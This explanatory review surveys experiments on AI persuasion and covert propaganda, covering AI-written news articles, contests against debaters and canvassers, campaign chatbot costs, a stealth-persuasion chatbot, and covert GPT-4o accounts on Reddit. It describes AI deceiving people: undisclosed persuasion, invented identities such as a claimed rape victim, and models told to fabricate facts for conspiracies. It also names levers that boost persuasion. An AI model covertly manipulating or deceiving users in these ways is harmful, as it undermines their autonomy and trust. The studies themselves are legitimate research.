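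This is a serious objection to the 23-point and 19-point effects. It weakens the comparison between them less, because readers of both kinds of article were asked the same question in the same way, so most of the inflation should cancel out. But if simply reading the claim produces most of the agreement, almost any competent article will score about the same, and the test would miss real differences in skill. Adding a control group that read only the claim, as a one-line news item, would have shown how much the rest of the article contributed.

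Nobody knows how long these effects would have lasted. Results from AI conversations, a different format, are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which talking with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect that persisted two months later. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's voice, the effect of a conversation was only 0.8% one week later.

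The choice of topics probably made persuasion easier. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that people may know little about these foreign policy questions, and that AI propaganda might do less to change which candidate a voter prefers. Michael Tomz, a co-author, said that elections are often close enough for small shifts to matter. AI-written messages can also shift opinion on familiar, divisive subjects. In three experiments with a total of 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found significant shifts on policies including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

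Respondents also saw the articles without the cues that readers normally use to judge a source, such as an unfamiliar website or a friend's recommendation. Knowing that AI wrote a text may not make it less persuasive, based on the findings of Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. A label naming the Russian or Iranian state might have a different effect, and a covert operation needs to hide that state's involvement.

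Goldstein and colleagues expected that testing a single reading would understate the danger, since AI could surround people with many differently worded articles making the same point. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on 1,200 people in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, again using real campaign messages as the baseline. Some participants saw several copies of one message from the #StopTheSteal or #Plandemic campaigns, a common tactic on social media, while others saw ChatGPT's rewordings of it. Neither treatment significantly raised belief in the false claims across the whole sample. The rewordings did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign, while the identical copies had no significant effect. But the difference between the two treatments was too small to distinguish from chance, so this outcome also shows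 no clear gain over copying and pasting. AI-text detectors failed to recognise the rewordings, which could help such posts stay on a platform and reach more people.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the GPT-3 experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest large test of written messages is *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), in which 25,982 Americans read short messages on ten US policy issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes or by human researchers. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and none was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side, which the leading models of 2024 already did every time.

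GPT-3's weakness fits the same pattern, since two off-topic articles accounted for about half of its shortfall. A modern model would almost certainly not make that mistake, so it should at least match the original propaganda. It is less clear whether it would do much better. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a ceiling on how persuasive written messages can be, but they did not train any model to persuade, and the models they tested are now old. Models from 2025 have since outperformed real campaign advertisements in survey experiments, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that newer models out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in live conversation. Neither result involves covert propaganda articles, but Wack and colleagues compared real propaganda articles that one site published before and after it adopted AI.

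Goldstein and colleagues have published their articles, data and analysis code, so the original survey would not be difficult to rerun. The most useful additions would be a current model, versions of the original propaganda articles polished by a fluent editor, a record of the time spent on each article, and a second round of questions some weeks later.

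## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

A chatbot, unlike an article, can answer a reader's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the best test of whether AI does this better than people. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, committing to the designs and main analyses before collecting any data, so they could not choose the most favorable comparison afterwards.

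The GPT-3 experiment had a modest baseline, but this one compared AI with some of the strongest human persuaders available, champion debaters and professional canvassers who had time to prepare and could win money.

### How the contest worked

The first three experiments dealt with ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted suicide or back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Participants came from Prolific, a platform for paid research, and earned about £12 an hour. They rated their agreement with one position on three scales from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with a partner who argued for that position, and they repeated the ratings after the conversation. They could leave after their second turn, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

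Another group, called an active control, chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Like the other participants, they answered the same questions twice, so their ratings show how far opinions drift when nobody is trying to change them. The researchers measured every persuader's effect against this group.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders came from four groups.

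| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific users | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

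The experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

### The size of AI's lead

AI beat all four groups. The canvassers moved opinion 6.9 points relative to the control, and AI moved it 5.9 points more, for a total effect nearly twice as large. The 95% confidence interval for AI's lead over the canvassers is 4.3 to 7.5 points. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each human group, so the margins of error for the other groups are probably similar. If so, the table is good evidence that AI outperformed the experts, but poor evidence about whether debaters are more persuasive than canvassers.

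The researchers assigned conversation partners at random, so the choice of persuader caused these differences. Unequal dropout can bias such a comparison, and in the first two experiments more people dropped out of the human conversations than out of the AI and control ones. However, AI was still more persuasive when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who had left.

These results are in points on an attitude scale, whereas the GPT-3 experiment measured the percentage of readers who agreed with a thesis. An average shift of 13 points on the scale could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. The results therefore don't show that conversation works less well than the propaganda articles, which raised agreement by 19 and 23 percentage points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg,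 Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) compared written messages and conversations directly. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more.

Earlier contests were closer. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between language models and humans. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate, which is a different test because a speaker can lose on points and still shift the audience. Llama 3.1 is also an older model, so the gap between the two results could come from the measure, the model or both.

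### Holding AI to human speed

In the second experiment, the researchers tested why AI wins. They gave the elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still beat them. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that was slowed down and limited to shorter messages, to match the debaters' earlier averages of 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. This version did no better than the coached debaters, with a lead of 0.0 points.

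Getting the models to write short messages took some arithmetic, because they followed word limits only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day:

Next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × AI's average so far) ÷ share of sample still to collect

For example, a model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would have a target of (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words for the second half. The lengths therefore match on average but not message by message. The test also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

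The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect any further difference between AI and human persuaders. This is a correlation between groups that also differed in other ways, but together with the speed test it makes a fairly good case that AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims.

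The participants also rated the slower, terser AI as more human, by 7.5 points. A covert operator's fake account will persuade better if it answers within seconds and includes dozens of facts, but it may also look like a machine. Hiding that could mean giving up much of AI's persuasive advantage.

### An operation short of staff

Even if AI only tied with coached champions, that would be a large gain for most propagandists, who don't employ champions. Conversation has always been expensive for them because every exchange occupies a member of staff. A hypothetical office of 100 people, each holding 14-minute conversations back to back for eight hours, could manage about 3,400 a day. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, each conversation would cost about £33 in wages. Real propaganda staff surely earn far less, but they are also likely to be less persuasive.

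The experiment limited the AI's speed within each conversation but not the number of conversations it could hold. A single model can hold thousands at once at a human pace, so even the restricted AI, which had no advantage within a conversation, would let an operator hold more conversations than its staff had time for. AI therefore gives an operator uplift in production with no loss of persuasion, and the unrestricted version gives uplift in persuasion as well.

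How much of this an operation could use depends on whether it can get accounts that survive a platform's checks and find thousands of strangers willing to talk. If it can find only 500 of them a day, the office of 100 people already has more staff than it needs, and AI would mainly save wages.

The human baseline was also weaker than it looks. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed them down. Staff at a propaganda office can keep a file of prepared facts and paste them in as needed. AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides, so prepared text might well close part of the gap. A better test of marginal uplift would give the human persuaders such a file and ideally add a group of people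 working with AI, since some operators would probably prefer that to full automation.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In their 2025 paper in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues examined how much an operator could gain by choosing or adapting a model. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with people in the UK, varying the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

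| Change | Added effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 rather than August 2024) | +3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | +2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

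The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and the researchers attribute the difference between them to OpenAI's further training. Personal targeting added less than half a point on average and never more than one point, even when the researchers trained models on participants' demographics and political views. Propagandists therefore have one less reason to collect personal data, since a generic model instructed to be informative achieves most of the effect.

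The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each draft reply would shift a person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the draft with the highest score. This method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Olejnik's test of small models did not measure persuasion, so this result supplies some of the missing evidence.

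This evidence does not quite show that a propagandist could do the same on a laptop. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured people's opinions. Few covert operations have such data. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the transcripts from the 2026 experiments to be shared, partly because someone could combine them with the recorded changes in opinion to train a more persuasive model.

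The AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the later version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. However, false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell but its effect on opinion did not rise. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. They are a problem for the public, though probably not for a propagandist.

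### When the message is false

An honest advocate could argue either side of most of these policy questions with facts. Propaganda often has to defend a false claim, and the model may then have no good facts to draw on.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie raised belief substantially when they argued for the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for models arguing against it. Models instructed to give only accurate information were far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Making up facts may add little to persuasion on an open policy question, where true arguments are plentiful, but a great deal when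 a false claim has no true arguments behind it.

Some of the results are less favourable to propagandists. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Later corrections also undid the change in belief. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts as well. Conversations that debunked a theory greatly improved what people wrote, but conversations that promoted one had little effect. An operator who wants people to spread a false story would therefore gain less than the change in belief suggests. The experiments did not include human persuaders, so they don't show how AI compares with a skilled liar.

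### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured persuasion by how much money participants gave up, rather than by how far they moved on an opinion scale. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

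The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, up from nearly three times in its first version, from June 2026. The ratio is unstable because the canvassers' effect is small and uncertain. In the first version, the confidence interval for that effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, and a true value near either end would give a very different multiple. The difference of about 15 pence between AI and the canvassers is a better summary. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. This objection is fair, especially because participants had only just received the money.

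*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British participants. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that encouraged them to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and voting reform. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate site, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

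The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight sets of instructions, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Across conditions, the correlation between effects on support for a petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

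Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as no evidence of a correlation, which doesn't show that there is none. The figures are based on only 15 conditions in the first experiment and 8 in the second. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first and nearly 0.8 in the second. Signing rates also varied little between the eight sets of instructions, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the most persuasive model in an attitude survey may not be the best at getting people to act.

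One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes shifted mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Many influence operations try to stir up sympathisers rather than convert opponents, and opinion surveys could miss this use of AI entirely. However, the petition experiments had no human campaigners, so only the donation experiment compared AI's effect on behaviour with that of professionals.

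### What remained months later

In September 2026, researchers recontacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers, a median of between 4.5 and 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded. When participants received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month.

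So AI's lead in a single conversation is mostly in short-term persuasion. An operation could hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, when it matters less that the effect fades, or it could repeat them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with these models would make the effect last, and the operation would have to get the person's attention each time.

### From a paid chat to covert propaganda

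These experiments used forced exposure, and participants had agreed to talk and were paid for it. Outside an experiment, people may ignore or block a covert account after its first message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The humans AI beat were also strangers to the participants, and the paper cautions that AI might not beat someone the audience knows and trusts.

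All the conversations took place in text, whereas canvassers normally persuade people in person, where tone and presence may help. The paper cites research that makes a large in-person advantage less likely, including a study in which political videos persuaded only slightly better than the same messages in writing. The text format is more of a problem for claims about fundraising than for claims about online propaganda, because the staff of a covert online operation also persuade people in text. But those staff have different skills from canvassers, such as building a believable fake identity over months, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

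An experiment on Reddit came closer to covert conditions, but it deceived people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, the forum whose threads Olejnik had used. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that would put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The baseline was ordinary users rather than paid propagandists. Posters on that forum also invite persuasion, so even these accounts did not have to win over an unwilling audience.

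## Persuasion when the audience must first be reached

AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in conversations with people researchers had paid to take part. A propagandist, like an ordinary political campaign, has to find an audience first. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Experiments with forced exposure guarantee the first step, so they measure only the second.

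In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. Under a different but quite reasonable assumption about advertising, the chatbot would cost more than advertising.

### What a persuaded voter costs

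The research began with two survey experiments on a total of 10,417 people from Prolific, a paid research platform. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI made no detectable difference.

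A second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also added two issues, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage, and on the five-point scale the advertisements did slightly better.

With persuasion roughly equal, the cost of finding an audience decides which method is cheaper:

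Cost per persuaded person = cost per person exposed ÷ share of those people persuaded

The researchers used the lasting effect on the tuition question as the share persuaded. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents for running the model. Offering a $1 reward brought the total down to $2.64 per conversation. Recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation.

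| Method | Cost per person exposed | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

The YouTube advertisement reaches people for far less money, but Chen and colleagues assume that it persuades only one viewer in 2,000. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and pay attention, whereas people waiting for a YouTube clip may look away. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experiment's effect would remain in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident about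 persuasion.

The whole comparison depends on this choice. The price of 5 cents a view also came from practitioners describing the 2024 election, while Google's own figures were between 0.27 and 0.81 cents. The table below shows the cost of advertising under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | At 5 cents a view | At 0.81 cents a view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $16 |
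| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 |

At the median answer, advertising is about 7 to 10 times cheaper than the chatbot. Even at the higher price per view, advertising is cheaper than every chatbot method if it retains more than about 2.1% of the effect it had in the survey.

The researchers acknowledge that, by contrast, they did not reduce their estimate of the chatbot's effect. Their comparison of transcripts suggests that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who arrived from Meta. If a conversation with someone from Meta had half the survey effect, the cost would rise from $74 to $147. The researchers also counted any conversation in which the person made at least one statement. With the $1 reward, 102 people did so, but only 73 made two statements, and counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about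 $73.

These choices make sense because the paper set out to argue that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, and assumptions that favour the chatbot make that conclusion safer. But the same assumptions make the paper a poor source for the claim that AI lowers the cost of persuasion.

The experiments measured agreement with a policy, and the researchers counted each additional supporter as a vote. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements shift vote choice by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so the true cost per vote is probably higher for both methods.

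### Too few people to talk to

A cheap method of persuasion is of limited use if it can reach few people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would mean persuading only 5,500 people. Meta has a far larger audience, but few of its users want to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (0.9%) made two or more statements to the chatbot.

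At that rate, showing the advertisement to a million people would produce about 8,800 conversations and persuade about 440 people. A YouTube advertisement with a million viewers would persuade 500 people under the researchers' lowest assumption and 7,000 under the median one. Once a conversation starts, the chatbot is 100 times as persuasive as the YouTube advertisement under the lowest assumption, but fewer than one person in 100 starts one.

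A covert operation might find it even harder to reach people. The advertisements came from a university, and Chen and colleagues note that people respond more readily to university sponsors. A propagandist would need a front organisation that looked equally trustworthy, and would have to keep Meta from closing its advertising account.

### More persuasive models, the same audience

Models improved quickly after these experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The comparison with advertisements comes from the first, run in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

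| Issue | Effect of chatbots | Effect of advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | +20.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | +13.6 | +5.9 |

All four models beat the advertisement on immigration, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison is sound because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left participants with a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from the 2025 experiments. Reweighting that effect to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9. With the original figure, the chatbots' lead would be about 4 points instead of nearly 8.

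The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 258 in the first 2025 experiment. This fits the finding from the contest with debaters that AI gains much of its advantage by supplying more information. However, explicit instructions to use information did not help overall. They reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the benefit Hackenburg and colleagues found from such instructions does not extend to every model.

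Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so their results must be reduced to account for fading before they are used in the cost formula. In the 2025 experiment, about 5 of the initial 13 points remained after a month, close to the 40% that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. If 40% of the newer models' 20.3-point effect on the immigration question also lasts, about 8 points would remain.

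| Ways of finding people for the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person, older model (5 points) | Cost per persuaded person, newer models (8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $46 |
| Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $33 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $30 |

The newer models are a large improvement and would more than halve the cost of persuasion compared with advertising at $100, but they would still cost far more than advertising at $7. At $3.68 per conversation, a chatbot would have to lastingly change the minds of about 52% of the people it talked to in order to match the $7 price. Alternatively, with an 8-point effect, each conversation would have to cost 57 cents.

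Nobody knows which of the two advertising prices is more accurate, because both come from the guesses of 12 people. An experiment could settle this by giving two teams the same budget and the same population of voters. One team would buy advertisements and the other would buy conversations, and the experimenters would then need to survey everyone in that population, including people who ignored both.

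### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections tried starting conversations with voters by text message. In October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of them were using chatbots to exchange messages with voters. The campaigns supplied approved material, and the chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

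Deseret News (2026) gives a rare figure for how many people respond. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos, an AI texting company, to message more than a million voters. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, a rate of about 1%. This is close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues achieved on Meta, although the two may have counted conversations differently.

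At that rate, a conversation costs about as much as 100 texts. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per text, each conversation would cost $2, a little less than recruiting someone through Prolific, and a chatbot with an 8-point lasting effect would cost $25 per persuaded person. Texts would have to cost about half a cent each to reach the 57-cent target. This calculation also assumes that the effect measured in surveys would be just as large among people who answer a political text, which no experiment has tested.

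Even a low price would not show that AI had made exposure cheaper, because campaigns could already send mass texts, and a text costs the same to send whether a person or an AI handles the reply. AI mainly saves the labour of answering. Over three weeks, 10,000 conversations come to about 480 a day. Held one at a time, at 14 minutes each, they would occupy about 14 full-time staff, and probably fewer, because one person can handle several text exchanges at once. The saving is real but modest for a campaign with the money to contact a million people.

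AI could lower the cost of reaching each person by raising the response rate. The co-founder of Convos told Deseret News that recipients could write back at any time with any question about the campaign, which might encourage more people to answer. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in political texting expected AI to be revolutionary, while others thought texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

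Voters may also object to AI outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, varying whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot and whether it aimed to persuade. They report less favorable reactions to chatbots and to attempts at persuasion. People's reactions to an imagined message are weak evidence of whether they would answer a real one. A covert operator would also avoid much of the objection to AI by posing as a human, which an openly run campaign may not be able to do.

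### Phone calls

AI can also argue by phone. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in the journal PNAS, in which AI callers talked with about 4,300 American adults about spending on national defence or on aid to the poor. The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Век (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026). The caller, which ran on GPT-4o, asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. On average, people moved towards the caller's side.

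The experiment tested whether male voices persuade better than female ones, and overall they did not. According to the researchers' summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, they randomly assigned the voice's apparent gender. All the callers were AI, so the results do not show how a human caller would have done and are not evidence of uplift.

These results also do not show how many people would answer such a call. The participants came from a survey panel, had already completed a questionnaire and knew they would be talking to an AI. A campaign that calls strangers would lose some of them before the first argument and others partway through the call.

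In an older test, from 2024, OpenAI compared AI voices with human ones. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports that voice conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and that the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings. Newer voice models may well do better, as newer text models have. AI voices could make political calls cheaper by replacing callers, but so far nobody has shown that they make the calls more persuasive.

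### A chatbot that already has its audience

The owner of a popular chatbot does not need to buy conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors who gained control of the AI systems people consult about politics could use them to run large persuasion campaigns. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this threat in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

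The study randomly assigned participants to three arms. People in the stealth arm used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view they held at the start, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. People in the control arm used an unmodified chatbot. People in the overt arm also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

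| Arm | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth, eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point |
| Overt, one conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points |

Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely opinions are spread, one openly persuasive conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli makes a broader version of this argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026).

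The strength of the result's support for that conclusion depends on its precision. If the arms were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a rough calculation puts the 95% margin of error for the stealth effect at about 0.09 standard deviations, or 4 points on the yes-or-no question. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would shrink this margin. On these assumptions, the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.12 standard deviations, or 5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a stealth effect near 21 points, but probably not one of 3 or 4 points, which could decide a close referendum.

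The result also depends on how often people talked about the policy, since the chatbot argued only when they did. If the subject came up for one user in ten, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of about 0.34 on the people who heard the arguments, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. If it came up for everyone, the arguments must have been weak. The overall effect is the same in both cases, but in the first, the chatbot's owner could increase it by making the chatbot raise the subject more often, at the risk that users would notice.

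Timing also accounts for part of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect may have had little time to fade. If it faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models changed people's views when told to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction. In the latter case, the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter, which is the kind of evidence needed to call an effect negligible. But this result applies to models that hadn't been told to persuade anyone, so it can't show that covert persuasion fails.

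The eight-week experiment is only indirect evidence of uplift for most propagandists. It concerns a company, or a government with power over one, steering people who come to its chatbot for help with other things. Someone running fake accounts can bring up any subject but has no users who return every day and trust those accounts. The experiment's control arm used an ordinary chatbot, which is the right comparison for judging the owner's influence but doesn't show what AI adds to a propagandist's existing tools.

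### Covert accounts on Reddit

The Zurich experiment with covert AI accounts on ChangeMyView came much closer to what such an operator does. Its results remain available in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, the researchers randomly chose one of three approaches. Some replies used only the text of the post. Others also used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their posting history. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had changed minds on the forum. In each case, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it went up after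 an average delay of about 15 minutes.

ChangeMyView users award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view. The researchers compared how often their own comments and those of human users earned deltas.

| Source of comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
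| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The three AI approaches were randomly assigned, so their results can be compared. Using personal information made no clear difference, which is consistent with the small effect of personal targeting in survey experiments. Training on the forum's successful comments seems to have made the replies worse.

The comparison with humans is less secure, because the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to people. Human users choose what to answer and may reply in seconds, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts and skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The AI's lead remained after the researchers accounted for how quickly each comment appeared. Its replies that used only the post also ranked in the 96th percentile among experienced users, who had earned at least 30 deltas. That is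 a more demanding baseline, but these users were also volunteers who picked their own posts. A fair test of uplift would have given some of the posts to paid writers, with time to prepare several drafts.

The results are also uncertain because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. If the three approaches were about equally common, the remaining posts produced roughly 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. That would still be twice the human rate, which might also fall if it included deleted posts. So the AI probably outperformed typical users, but the claimed margin of three to six times is too uncertain to rely on.

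After an ethical backlash ended the experiment, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI comments, according to *How Far Did They Go?*, which analyzes them. Other researchers can therefore study the accounts' tactics, including the identities and expertise they claimed. The withdrawal does not mean the numbers are wrong, but they are interim results from a short abstract, and the same ethical objections make it unlikely that anyone will repeat the experiment.

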